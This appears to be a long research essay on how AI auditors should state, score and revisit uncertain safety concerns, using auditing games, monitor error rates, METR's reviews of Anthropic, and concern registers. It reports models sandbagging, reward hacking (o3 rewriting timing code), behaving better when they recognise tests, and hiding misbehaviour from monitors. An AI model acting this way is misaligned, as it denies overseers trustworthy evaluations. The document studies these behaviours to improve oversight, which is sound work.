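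The largest difference between tornado warnings and audit warnings may be that a developer can gain when people ignore an auditor. It can use the auditor's past false alarms to cast doubt on a new warning. Van der Bles and colleagues tested how 1,050 people responded to uncertainty in figures on a politically contested subject, migration to the UK. Those with negative attitudes to immigration trusted the figures less, but stating the uncertainty affected them in much the same way as everyone else. This is mildly encouraging, though nobody in that experiment was trying to persuade participants that the uncertainty made the figures worthless.

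A developer may also ignore a warning that it fully believes, because much of the harm from a faulty model may fall on other people, and clearer wording cannot change that incentive. The game did not include this problem, since the same person paid for both the salt and the accidents.

Auditors could test some of these questions themselves. They could describe the same concern in two ways, send each version to randomly chosen people who buy AI systems for companies, and ask what they would do. With about 50 people per version, the auditors would have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.55 standard deviations, the size that van der Bles and colleagues found for vague wording. Detecting an effect of 0.15 would take about 700 people per version. Recruiting that many is feasible among corporate buyers, but probably not among the much smaller number of officials who regulate frontier AI.

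## How often auditors' suspicions turn out right

A reader who understands "20%" as the auditor meant it can still be misled, because the auditor's 20% concerns may almost never prove real. Publishing low-confidence concerns helps readers only if the stated confidence matches how often such concerns prove real. Forecasters call this calibration. If an auditor is well calibrated, about one in five of the concerns it rates as 20% likely prove real, and about four in five of those it rates as 80% likely.

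Poor calibration can lead readers to act on too many concerns or too few. If an auditor rates concerns 20% likely but only one in fifty is real, a customer who should act on anything more than 5% likely will act on all of them needlessly. A customer with a 30% threshold will ignore concerns with the same rating, which is a mistake if half of them are real.

An auditor also has to tell faulty models from sound ones. If 10% of models have some fault, an auditor who gives every model a 10% chance is perfectly calibrated but tells readers nothing about any particular model. The Brier score takes both qualities into account. It is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the concern was real and 0 if it was not. Lower scores are better, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25. Exaggeration doesn't pay under this rule. An auditor who believes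 the probability is q but states p expects a penalty of

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p²,

which is smallest when p equals q.

### Exercises in which the truth was known

With a real model, auditors may never learn whether a suspicion was right. Researchers therefore train a fault into a model and ask people to find it without telling them what it is. In 2025 Samuel Marks and others gave four teams a model with a hidden objective: to exploit flaws in the system that scored its answers during training. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams found the objective. Those three had the model's weights and training data, while the fourth could only exchange messages with the model. The exercise included no models without a planted fault, so it could not show how often the teams would have raised a false alarm.

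*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes an exercise led by UK AISI that included sound models as well as sandbagging ones. Sandbagging is deliberate underperformance on a test, which can make a dangerous model look weak. One team prepared five models and trained two of them to do badly unless the prompt contained a hidden trigger. It also gave some models odd but harmless habits. A second team spent 160 person-hours reading the models' answers, trying different prompts and examining internal activity. It then had another 80 person-hours in which it could also train the models. The table shows how likely the second team thought it was that each model was sandbagging.

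| Model | What it really was | Before training access | After training access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbagging on many kinds of task | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Sandbagging on hacking tasks only | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Sound, but overused double negatives | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Sound, but sometimes switched languages | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Sound, a disguised copy of a small model | 95% | 95% |

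Before it could train the models, the team wrote that "the only model that should be deployed is Cedar". Its first probabilities implied that almost four models were sandbagging, but only two were. Its Brier score was 0.63 at that stage and 0.45 at the end. The team would have scored better both times by answering 50% for every model.

Training access helped with Cedar, whose scores rose sharply after training on a single worked example. The team ran out of time to try this on the hacking tasks, and it became less suspicious of Oak even though its suspicion was correct. Training also raised some sound models' scores, so it could not cleanly separate sound models from unsound ones.

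These probabilities probably overstate what the team believed. To win, the team had to give at least 90% to each sandbagging model and no more than 50% to each model that wasn't sandbagging, and Taylor and colleagues think this encouraged exaggeration. The two estimates of 49% were just under the 50% limit. Anyone who scores auditors on their past concerns should use a rule like the Brier score instead of such cut-offs.

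The false alarms had several causes. Yew was a copy of the small model the team used as its trusted reference, with extra layers that only made it look bigger. The team expected a larger model to do better, so it found Yew's failures suspicious. An AI agent that helped read transcripts treated Baobab's score of 49.9% on a science test as possible evidence that the model was aiming for an unremarkable result. The team correctly suspected Oak, but partly by luck, because it was most confident about a set of reasoning tasks on which Oak was performing normally.

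In a practice round with simpler models, the investigators had caught one of two sandbagging models, become moderately suspicious of the other and raised no false alarms. The final round was harder because another team was trying to fool them. Faults that arise by accident may be easier to find than faults hidden on purpose. Taylor and colleagues say that ten models and one team of investigators are too few to estimate error rates.

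AuditBench is larger but uses an AI investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, in place of people. Sheshadri and colleagues trained 56 models to each show one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. They also trained the models not to confess. The investigator questioned each model and made ten guesses, and a run counted as a success if any guess was right.

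| Exercise | Faults found | Faults missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marks and others | 3 of 4 teams | 1 of 4 teams | No sound models |
| Sandbagging, practice round | 1 of 2 | 1 of 2 | 0 of 3 |
| Sandbagging, before training access | 1 of 2 | 1 of 2 | 3 of 3 |
| Sandbagging, after training access | 1 of 2 | 1 of 2 | 2 of 3 |
| AuditBench, conversation only | 35.5% of runs | 64.5% of runs | No sound models |
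| AuditBench, best extra tool | 58.0% of runs | 42.0% of runs | No sound models |

Success depended heavily on how the researchers had trained the models. Averaged across the tools, the investigator succeeded in 51.3% of runs with the easiest group of models and 22.2% with the hardest. Nobody knows which group is most like a future frontier model with a real fault.

Because the investigator gets ten guesses, its success rate also overstates how reliable each guess is. If at most one guess in each list was right, fewer than 6% of the guesses were correct even with the best tool. An auditor who published all ten as concerns would have to give each a low probability.

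Some tools made investigators less likely to find a model's real faults. One adjusted the model's internal activity to make it more honest, but the model then often reported faults it did not have, and the investigator's success rate fell to 22.3%. Another supplied records of earlier tests, many of which gave the model a chance to commit sabotage. Investigators who read these records often looked for self-preservation, which they otherwise almost never did, and missed faults they would normally have found. Human auditors who expect a particular danger could also miss other faults.

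### Why rare faults produce doubtful alarms

An auditor may know how often its detector makes mistakes and still state the wrong level of confidence. METR (2025) tested monitors, which are AI models instructed to look for misbehaviour, on runs it had already labelled. At a setting that wrongly flagged 5% of the runs without misbehaviour, the best monitors caught about 80% to 90% of the runs with it.

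Suppose a model cheats in 2% of 10,000 runs, and an auditor uses a monitor that flags 85% of cheating runs and 5% of honest ones. The monitor will flag 170 of the 200 cheating runs and 490 of the 9,800 honest ones, so only about 26% of the flagged runs involve cheating. If the model cheated in 20% of runs, the figure would be 81% with the same monitor. An auditor who was 85% confident that each flagged run involved cheating would therefore be badly overconfident in the first case.

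METR advises using such monitors where people can check some of the flagged runs by hand. Chen, Rabanser and colleagues, in *Emerging trends in AI agent evaluation*, likewise warn that tools for inspecting large numbers of transcripts need evaluation themselves. An auditor could also check a random sample of unflagged runs to see how much the monitor was missing.

### Reassuring results and test recognition

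Reassuring findings need calibration too, which is harder when models recognise tests. In a study summarised in METR's *Notes* on 16 November 2026, Uzay Girit, Kaivu Hariharan and Leni Shor had AI agents explore 19 alignment tests and 36 capability tests, and found that recent models were increasingly able to tell the two kinds apart. The models often noticed that an environment looked fake or that a task was a honeypot, meaning one that tempts them to misbehave.

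A model with this skill could try its hardest on capability tests and behave well only on alignment tests. The auditor would then have good evidence of what the model can do but much weaker evidence of what it is inclined to do. A model that can recognise a test doesn't necessarily act on that knowledge, however. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) therefore examined both whether models could distinguish tests from real use and how inclined they were to do so. UK AISI found no research sabotage by three earlier Claude models but cautioned that a sophisticated model might attempt sabotage only when confident of success.

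An informal experiment in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) gives an idea of how large the effect can be. In it, peralice added one line to a honeypot task, telling the model that the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour.

| Anthropic model | Cheating rate without the line | Cheating rate with the line |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 57% | 53% |
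| Claude Fable 5.2 | 34% | 7% |

The newer model cheated about 40% less often than the older one without the line, and almost 90% less often with it. An auditor whose test was as obvious as that line would have greatly overstated the improvement. The experiment took only a couple of days, and its author called the results very tentative.

Anthropic used an AI judge to measure how often its models' choices were influenced by recognizing a test. Working from readings of the model's internal activity, the judge concluded that this had happened in 43% of audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, up from 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that the company's system card gives little information about whether this made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. Without that information, readers have reason to trust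 the results less but can't tell which way to adjust them.

Sometimes the adjustment is towards less danger. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment*, published in December 2026, describes models that often reasoned about the test itself, yet respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. OpenAI found this somewhat surprising. Models that did better in the tests still tended to do better in real use, so the tests remained useful for comparing models even though they understated how often models respected warnings. An auditor could therefore be fairly confident that one model is safer than another, but have little confidence in any estimate of how often either one misbehaves.

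### METR's early warning about o3

METR's tests of OpenAI's o3 in April 2025 raised a concern that is now old enough to check against later evidence. The Decoder's *Safety assessments show that OpenAI's o3 is probably the company's riskiest* reported that, during a three-week evaluation before release, METR saw the model game its tests in about 1–2% of attempts. In one case, o3 changed the functions that timed its program to make the program seem extremely fast.

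There was never much doubt that o3 had cheated, because METR could see the code. METR was less certain about its concern that ordinary tests were becoming inadequate for detecting such risks, but later evidence supports it. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated so often that the cheating spoiled METR's main measurement of that model. The 44 incidents in METR's Frontier Risk Report included faked results and, as The Decoder noted, agents actively trying to hide what they had done.

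METR also worried that a model might hide its abilities in early tests and behave differently after release. Later cheating doesn't confirm this concern, because cheating raises a model's test score and hiding abilities lowers it. Anyone assessing METR's warning should therefore count the concern about cheating as supported and the concern about hidden abilities as unresolved.

The later results also don't show how much cheating has increased. METR's 1–2% came from difficult test tasks, while OpenAI's 0.25% for GPT-5.6 Sol came from everyday coding work and covered other misbehaviour as well as cheating. NIST, the US standards agency, has written that other evaluators also found models cheating, but its example is METR's own work, so it isn't independent confirmation.

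### Suspicions that weakened, and dangers nobody expected

The o3 warning is well known partly because later events supported it. Judging auditors only by such cases would overstate how often they are right, so any estimate also has to count the suspicions that were not borne out.

One example is peralice's post about Claude Fable 5.2, though it was not a formal audit. In the title, peralice originally called the model "Very, Very Paranoid". After another researcher commented, peralice was no longer sure this was true, changed the title and left a note explaining why. The note lets later readers see that the claim had weakened.

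The same post describes a suspicion that its author, peralice, nearly dismissed. Automatic graders had marked a few of the model's solutions as cheating, and peralice at first assumed the graders were wrong because the model seemed so honest. On looking closer, peralice found that the model had misstated the numbers in its own code. Recording a false alarm after the first look would have been a mistake.

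Evaluators can also fail to suspect something that turns out to be true. According to thezvi, METR's team did not expect to find substantial acceleration when it began studying Anthropic's pace of progress in 2026. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of 1.15 to 1.3 that year. METR estimated a factor of about 2, with a range that began near the top of Greenblatt's. One surprise doesn't prove poor calibration, since a well-calibrated forecaster should be surprised now and then. But a record that listed only published concerns would leave out such mistakes.

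### Going-concern warnings in accounting

Financial auditors have issued uncertain warnings for much longer than AI auditors have. They give a going-concern warning when they have substantial doubt that a company will survive for about another year, and researchers can later check whether it did. US studies have generally found that most companies with a warning survive the year, and that many companies that go bankrupt (around half in some samples) had no warning in their last audit report.

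Such warnings can be informative even though both results look bad. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 companies will fail within a year, and that auditors warn about 100 companies, including ten of the 20. Then 90% of the warned companies survive, and half of the failures come without a warning. Yet a warned company has a 10% chance of failing, compared with about 1.1% for the others. A warning that readers took to mean "about 10% likely to fail" would be perfectly calibrated.

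The standard wording gives no probability, so nobody can tell whether a 10% failure rate would be too low or about right. If auditors of AI models wrote only that they "have concerns", their readers would have the same problem.

A going-concern warning may also affect whether the company fails. Lenders and suppliers may withdraw credit from a company that would otherwise have survived. Studies of whether this happens have had mixed results, partly because companies that receive warnings are already weaker than others. A warning can also prevent a failure by prompting owners to put in more money.

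A warning about an AI model may prevent the harm it predicts, because the developer can fix the fault. If fixed faults counted as false alarms, auditors would score worse when developers acted on their warnings. Reviewers should judge a warning by whether the tested version had the fault on the date of the report. This requires the developer to keep a copy of that version for later testing.

### The record that auditors would need to publish

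To measure calibration, outsiders would need the auditor's original wording of each concern, its probability, the date and the exact model version. The auditor should also say in advance what result would confirm or refute the concern and who will decide. In AuditBench, some investigators saw a model grow steadily more enthusiastic and mistook this for excessive agreement with users. Without a rule fixed beforehand, an auditor could count such a near miss as a success.

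OpenAI and Apollo Research have partly taken this step. According to thezvi, they named four claims for Apollo to examine before it began its embedded assessment. One is that models have not attempted to subvert safeguards during internal use, which a single transcript could refute. Another is that "strong" evaluations do not elicit subversion, which is harder to judge because people may disagree about which evaluations are strong. If Apollo's report gave a probability for each claim, others could score those probabilities later.

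The record must also include unresolved concerns, because the resolved ones may not be typical. Suppose an auditor rates 40 concerns as 20% likely and exactly eight are real, so it is perfectly calibrated. Developers confirm six of the real ones but disprove only nine of the 32 false ones, since they have less reason to pursue a suspicion that seems unfounded. Of the 15 resolved concerns, 40% were real, so the auditor's 20% estimate looks far too low. Reporting the 25 open cases as well would keep readers from being misled, though they would know only that the true share lay between 15% and 78%.

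An auditor's track record should include concerns it reported only to the developer. Otherwise, the auditor could publish its successes and leave its mistakes in private reports. It could publish the totals without confidential details, for example by stating that it privately rated 30 concerns as 10% to 30% likely, of which five have proved real, 12 have proved false and 13 remain open. It should score its reassuring claims the same way. A maintained register of concerns could supply most of this information.

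Even a complete record would take time to become useful. A perfectly calibrated auditor who gives each of twenty independent concerns a 20% chance of being real should expect four to be real, but chance would often produce anything from one to seven. An outsider would need a little over 100 resolved cases to have an 80% chance of noticing that an auditor's "20%" concerns were real only 10% of the time. Several concerns about the same model would provide less information than the same number about different models, because concerns about one model may all depend on the same assumption.

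Auditors could get some evidence of their accuracy sooner by regularly testing themselves on models with planted faults. These tests should include many sound models, since faults are probably less common in real models than in UK AISI's game, where two in five models had them. The scoring should reward honest probabilities, and the investigators should not know how many models are faulty.

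## How uncertain findings can be stored and revisited

A concern register is a maintained list of unresolved concerns, with the evidence, status and next review date for each. It could give outsiders the record they need to score an auditor. Unlike an audit report, a register changes after publication. A customer who reads a March audit report in December cannot tell whether anyone has looked at the concerns again.

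### What the register holds and who keeps it

An entry in the register starts with what the auditor reported, including the claim, its likelihood and the result that would settle it. It also contains what someone would need to revisit the finding: a permanent number, the exact model version, the location of the evidence, the person responsible, a list of who may read the entry and a date for the next review. The auditor never overwrites an old probability, but adds a dated revision with the reason for the change, so that it can't make its past estimates look more accurate than they were.

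The auditor is best placed to keep the record of uncertain findings because it knows what its tests can and cannot show. The developer should be able to see and reply to entries about its own models, but not close them. Auditors can lose access, run out of money or move on to other work, so a regulator could hold a copy and take over any entries the auditor abandons.

An auditor should reopen an entry when the developer releases a new model, since a fault may carry over from the old one. It should also reopen one when it gains access to more evidence or when an incident resembles the concern. A set review date covers entries that none of these events prompts the auditor to revisit. Closing an entry requires more care, because a reader could assume that any closed entry was disproved.

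| Closing status | When the auditor uses it | What readers can conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed | The result named in advance occurred, or the developer reproduced the fault | That version had the fault, whether or not the developer has since fixed it |
| Refuted | A test that would probably have revealed the fault did not | The fault is unlikely, with the remaining probability stated |
| Superseded | A newer entry covers the same question, usually for a newer model | Nothing about whether the old concern was right |
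| No longer checkable | The model, transcripts or settings are gone | The last stated probability is the best available |

### An invented entry and its two revisions

The entry below is invented. It continues the example of the imaginary coding model that may leave failed software tests out of its reports when it expects nobody to check.

| Version | What prompted it | Failed tests left out when nobody would check, and when somebody would | Probability |
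|---|---|---|---|
| Opened, 2 March | First audit | 9 of 100 runs, and 3 of 100 | 30% |
| First revision, 1 June | Set review date | 14 of 300 runs, and 10 of 300 | 5% |
| Second revision, 15 September | Access to real users' sessions | 40 of 1,000 sessions, and 15 of 1,000 | 60% |

In June the auditor repeated its test with instructions of equal length and found no clear difference. If the fault was real and the true difference was six percentage points, the new test had a 13% chance of missing it. If there was no fault, the test had a 97.5% chance of finding nothing. The starting odds of 3 to 7 that the fault was real therefore became 3 × 0.13 to 7 × 0.975, or about 1 to 17.5, a probability of about 5%. The auditor kept the entry open because the fault would be severe and scripted tests might not show how the model treats real users.

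In September the developer let the auditor examine real sessions in which a software test had failed. The model omitted the failure 2.5 percentage points more often (95% interval 1.1 to 3.9) when the user had not asked to see the logs. Users who ask for logs may also give the model different work, so the auditor judged this result only five times as likely if the fault was real as if it was not.

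The auditor also found a mistake in its June calculation. It had assumed that the fault would be as large as the first runs suggested, but differences that stand out in small samples are often larger than the true difference. If the true difference was 2.5 points, the June test would have missed it about two-thirds of the time, so the June probability should have been about 23%. Multiplying the corresponding odds by five gives a probability of about 60%. The auditor could find the mistake because the entry recorded how the 5% had been calculated.

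To settle the question, the auditor would replay real sessions on the March version of the model, changing only whether the user says someone will read the logs. If the developer has deleted that version, the auditor will have to close the entry as no longer checkable and leave the probability at 60%.

### What a recheck requires

Transcripts let a later reviewer rescore the same runs, for example with a different rule for borderline cases. They should include the model's reasoning where the developer allows it. To repeat a test, the reviewer also needs the instructions, the tools the model could use, the limits on time and text, and the scoring code. To learn how the same model would behave under different conditions, the reviewer must be able to run that exact version. A product name is not enough to identify the version, because developers sometimes update a model without renaming it.

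The Hugging Face attack shows that transcripts can leave important questions unanswered when nobody can run the model. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt had many transcripts but could not query the main model involved. OpenAI said that after the incident it had deactivated and encrypted the model and restricted it from research access, and its own researchers could not use it either. The transcripts showed what the agents did and what reasons they wrote down, but not whether they would have attacked under slightly different instructions. Locking away a model that has broken into another company's systems is reasonable, and an encrypted model, unlike a deleted one, may still be available for a recheck under strict controls.

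The same investigation shows why auditors should keep original transcripts as well as summaries. An AI agent that helped with the analysis wrote up one episode without making clear that the behaviour was malicious and deceptive, so anyone who had only that account would have underestimated the concern. METR also warned in October 2026 that AI systems may start to cover up evidence of misbehaviour. Auditors should therefore store their copies where the tested model cannot change them.

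Many published claims could not be rechecked even on the day they appeared. *From Claim to Check* (Chaudhury, 2026) examined 61 claims from 16 public documents by 12 model developers and found that outsiders could verify 13 of them (21%) using only the information released with the claims. The main obstacles were ambiguous wording, incomplete descriptions of the test and lack of access to what the evaluation had used. The study was a proof of concept with its own scoring scheme, and a claim that outsiders could not verify may still be true. An auditor can easily avoid the first two obstacles while writing the report, but may be unable to fix them a year later if nobody remembers the details.

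Keeping the model is the developer's job, since few auditors are allowed to hold its weights. The auditor can keep a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint computed from the file, and use it later to confirm that the developer has provided the same version. In November 2025 Anthropic committed to preserving the weights of its publicly released models for at least as long as the company exists. At least one developer therefore considers long-term storage practical, although the commitment does not give auditors access. Auditors of listed US companies must keep their working papers for seven years, which would be a sensible minimum for transcripts and settings too.

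### Doubts inside a safety case

A register lists concerns but does not show how much of a developer's argument would fail if one of them were true. Engineers in industries such as nuclear power and railways deal with this by writing a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe for a particular use. Its broad claims rest on narrower ones, and the narrowest rest on evidence. A reason to doubt any part of the argument is called a defeater.

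John Goodenough, Charles Weinstock and Ari Klein of Carnegie Mellon University distinguished three kinds of defeater. Suppose a safety case claims that the imaginary coding model reports failed tests honestly, and the evidence is that it did so in 200 runs.

| Kind of defeater | What it attacks | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Rebutting | The claim | In some real sessions, the model left out a failed test. |
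| Undermining | The evidence | The scoring program overlooked some omissions. |
| Undercutting | The step from the evidence to the claim | The model recognised the 200 runs as tests. |

The writer of the safety case records each defeater beside the part it casts doubt on and tries to eliminate it with further evidence. Any that remain are residual doubts, and the writer has to explain why the system is acceptable despite them. The number of eliminated defeaters is a poor measure of confidence. Eliminating four out of five does not make a claim 80% likely, because the fifth may be enough to undermine the claim on its own, and the count leaves out any defeaters that nobody has thought of.

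An auditor's unresolved concern may cast doubt on a claim in the developer's safety case, so each entry in a register of concerns could include the claim affected. If the auditor later raised the probability that the concern is valid from 5% to 60%, the developer would know which conclusions to reconsider.

Safety cases go out of date when the model or its use changes. *Dynamic safety cases for frontier AI* (Cârlan, Gomez and colleagues, 2024) proposes connecting the claims in a safety case to safety performance indicators, which are measurements with preset limits. When monitoring shows that a value has crossed its limit, software marks the claims that depend on it for people to review. If the limit for the imaginary model were omissions in 2% of sessions with a failed test, the September sample would have prompted a review, because the model left out the failure in 55 of 2,000 sessions,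 or 2.75%. Cârlan and colleagues demonstrated their method on a template argument about hacking ability, so there is little evidence that it works in practice. The method also depends on choosing the right measurements.

Anthropic's sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6 used a simpler form of the same idea, listing claims that would have to remain true for the assessment to apply to later models. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* objected that the list omitted a condition from the company's 2025 report, that no other major AI developer used a Claude model at scale. If another developer did so with weaker safeguards, Anthropic's argument about sabotage at other companies would be much less convincing. A register could list such an event as a reason to reopen the relevant entry.

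### How METR has revised its reviews

METR's reviews of Anthropic already have several features of a register. In the March 2026 review, METR listed its disagreements and graded each as minor, significant or critical. It found no critical issues, meaning ones likely to affect the key conclusion. METR marked some issues as resolved by private correspondence. For example, it had suggested checking whether the model wrote about its decisions to cheat on impossible tasks, but dropped the issue when Anthropic replied that the model generally did. Readers can see that METR had this doubt, but they can't see the evidence that settled it.

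Anthropic revised its report during the review, so METR published two versions of its own. METR removed nine issues, two of them significant, from the second version and reprinted all nine in an appendix to the first. It also went from mostly agreeing to agreeing with one of Anthropic's four main claims, that models trained under the company's current practices were relatively unlikely to have dangerous goals. But METR made these changes in response to Anthropic's revisions, and a better-argued report does not make a model safer. A register should therefore record whether the auditor closed an entry because of new evidence about the model or because the developer changed its text.

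METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (May 2026) found Anthropic's argument inadequate and said METR would probably have rejected the conclusion based on the original report alone. METR still agreed that the risk from Claude Opus 4.6 was very low, because METR's own tests and months of public use had since given no sign that the model could automate research in an important field. That judgement was reasonable in May, but evidence from after the release could not have justified Anthropic's confidence in February. A register would need two entries, one recording that the argument was inadequate, which METR confirmed, and one on the model's ability, which later evidence made less worrying.

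METR published two versions of this review and recommended that readers use the original. The updated version accounted for corrections that METR expected Anthropic to make. METR also promised another version if Anthropic's final changes materially affected METR's opinions.

One of those corrections concerned a survey of 16 Anthropic employees, and METR's doubts about such surveys can be followed through three sets of documents. At first, three of the 16 thought Claude Opus 4.6 could likely be made into a replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months, and two thought this was already possible. Anthropic followed up with those five and then reported that none of the 16 believed it could be done in that time. In March, METR listed the possible pressure on the five to change their answers as a minor issue. By May, it had learned that one of them never directly answered the question,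 and it called Anthropic's summary inaccurate. It also objected that the most reassuring answer available was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", which covers probabilities from 0% to almost 50%.

METR considered staff opinion again in November. According to Infobae, employees had estimated in informal polls that the newest model let them work up to 12 times faster, and METR treated these estimates as very weak evidence. It noted that people had answered with little effort and that an individual's speedup is not the same as the company's. In May, METR had worried that a survey made models look less capable than they were, whereas these polls might have made them look more helpful than they were. METR distrusted both, which suggests that it was judging the method rather than the result.

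METR also returned to its main substantive objection. In May it had warned that AI could greatly accelerate AI research before fully automating it, so ruling out full automation was not enough. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined this possibility. Staff said that AI mostly assisted them and rarely worked alone, yet progress had roughly doubled in speed. By then METR also had better evidence than a survey. In May it had recommended that Anthropic track measures such as algorithmic efficiency and spending on research inputs. thezvi lists historical data on algorithmic efficiency and spending on AI agents among the material METR received.

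This supports METR's warning, but the November work concerned later models, so it doesn't show that accepting the conclusion about Claude Opus 4.6 was wrong. Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* describes the line Anthropic had drawn as the point where AI speeds up its research enough to make two years of progress in one. A register would keep the Opus 4.6 entry closed and have a linked entry for the July models that METR thought might have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

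Anthropic's redactions would make the November judgement hard for outsiders to recheck. METR included a table of which important evidence it could and could not discuss, but much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. If another auditor disagreed, readers could not tell whether that auditor had interpreted the same evidence differently or had seen less of it.

In March 2026, METR also corrected the modelling behind its time horizons, which lowered its estimates for recent models by up to 20%. Its estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 fell from about 14.5 hours to about 12. This change is small compared with the wide interval around the estimate, but an auditor that had opened an entry because the estimate exceeded a fixed limit of 13 hours would have to review that entry. Each entry should therefore name the version of the analysis it relies on, so that the auditor can find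 every entry affected by a correction.

### Drug signals and gene variants

Since 2008, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has posted a quarterly list, required by a 2007 law, of potential signals of serious risk that it has identified in reports of side effects. Each entry names the drug and the possible risk, and the FDA later adds what it decided. The agency warns that a drug's presence on the list does not mean the drug causes the problem.

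In a 2022 BMJ study, Meera Dhodapkar and colleagues followed the 603 signals that the FDA listed from 2008 to 2019. By December 2021, the FDA had resolved about 70% of them, and nearly 80% of the resolved signals had led to regulatory action, usually a change to the drug's label. About 55% of all the signals had therefore led to action. That share could rise to as much as 85%, depending on how the FDA resolves the open signals, which were all at least two years old.

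These figures suggest that a public list of unproven concerns need not consist mostly of false alarms. However, the FDA screens reports before it lists a signal, and it may change a label as a precaution. At least a third of the regulatory actions on signals from 2014 and 2015 were not corroborated by published research. An AI auditor with a 3% reporting threshold should expect far fewer of its entries to lead to confirmation or action.

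Genetic testing laboratories sort gene variants into five classes, from benign to pathogenic. The middle class is "uncertain significance", and doctors are generally advised not to base treatment on such a variant alone. Jacqueline Mersch and colleagues (2018) studied a large laboratory's tests for inherited cancer risk between 2006 and 2016, including 26,670 different variants that the laboratory had first called uncertain.

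| What happened to the uncertain variants | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The laboratory reclassified them | 2,048 of 26,670 | 7.7% |
| Of those, it moved them to benign or likely benign | 1,867 of 2,048 | 91.2% |
| Of those, it moved them to pathogenic or likely pathogenic | 178 of 2,048 | 8.7% |

The laboratory eventually reclassified about a quarter of the uncertain results it had reported to patients, more than the first row suggests, because common variants appear in many patients and so provide more evidence. Concerns about widely used models may likewise be easier to resolve than concerns about models with few users. Variants that proved harmful took longer to settle, with a median of nearly two years, compared with a little over one year for harmless ones. An auditor that closed every entry after 18 months could therefore miss a disproportionate share of the real problems.

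The resolved variants, like auditors' resolved concerns, may not be typical, so the 91% figure may not hold for unresolved ones. The comparison with AI is also limited because a gene variant stays the same for decades while evidence accumulates, whereas a developer may replace a model within months. An auditor can wait for better evidence only if the developer has kept the model.

### Stale suspicions, leaks, lawsuits and upkeep

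A suspicion could stay on a company's record for years after the reason to believe it is gone. Review dates help if an entry moves to an archive once nobody has renewed it and customers can no longer use the model. The archive should show the outcome as prominently as the original claim. People may still circulate the old version, so the auditor should notify everyone who received it. The laboratory in the genetics study did this by issuing nearly 60,000 amended reports to doctors. Some readers will still remember only the accusation, which is a good reason to keep the weakest entries private.

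A register is also an attractive target for thieves because it collects the weaknesses of several companies in one place. METR (2026) disclosed two security incidents. In March, attackers stole a key that gave access to public models and used up a substantial amount of credit. In May, attackers probed METR's systems and tried and failed to reach internal data through an access point METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes the attackers obtained no sensitive information, but it treated both incidents as near misses and spent more on security. An auditor can limit the damage from a theft by keeping the register separate from the evidence, with transcripts in encrypted storage and the most dangerous details held only by the developer.

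Some information is sensitive even when no attacker is involved. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, who accepted that the company's redactions made METR's work harder to check. He argued that publishing exactly what was driving the acceleration could give other developers a roadmap. This is a fair reason to keep evidence out of a public register but not out of the private one, where a second auditor could inspect it under the same confidentiality terms.

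Lawyers may object to any dated record of what a company suspected, since somebody harmed by a model could use it in court. A company might also sue an auditor over a concern that proves false. Calling a finding uncertain does not prevent a lawsuit. In South Carolina, the mother of a boy who died in 2008 sued a laboratory that had reported one of his gene variants as of uncertain significance. She argued that evidence available at the time linked the variant to a severe form of epilepsy.

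A record can also help a defendant if it shows that the company investigated promptly or that the auditor stated its evidence and doubts accurately. A 2005 US law lets hospitals report safety problems to specialist organisations and generally keeps those reports out of court, while leaving the underlying medical records available. Legislators could reduce the remaining risk with a similar rule that protects entries in a confidential AI register without hiding the incidents themselves. Until then, auditors and developers will have to rely on their contracts, which cannot bind an injured customer.

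Keeping entries up to date is expensive for small teams. If an auditor has 40 open entries and spends three hours on each every quarter, the reviews take 480 hours a year, about a quarter of one person's working time. Reviewing the ten most severe entries quarterly and the other 30 once a year would reduce this to 210 hours, not counting new tests. Larger organisations can afford this. METR, for example, reported in August 2026 that it had raised around $71 million in commitments in six months. An auditor that gets four days with a model may have no budget for reviews after the contract ends, so the developer could pay for them in advance, on terms that do not depend on the results.
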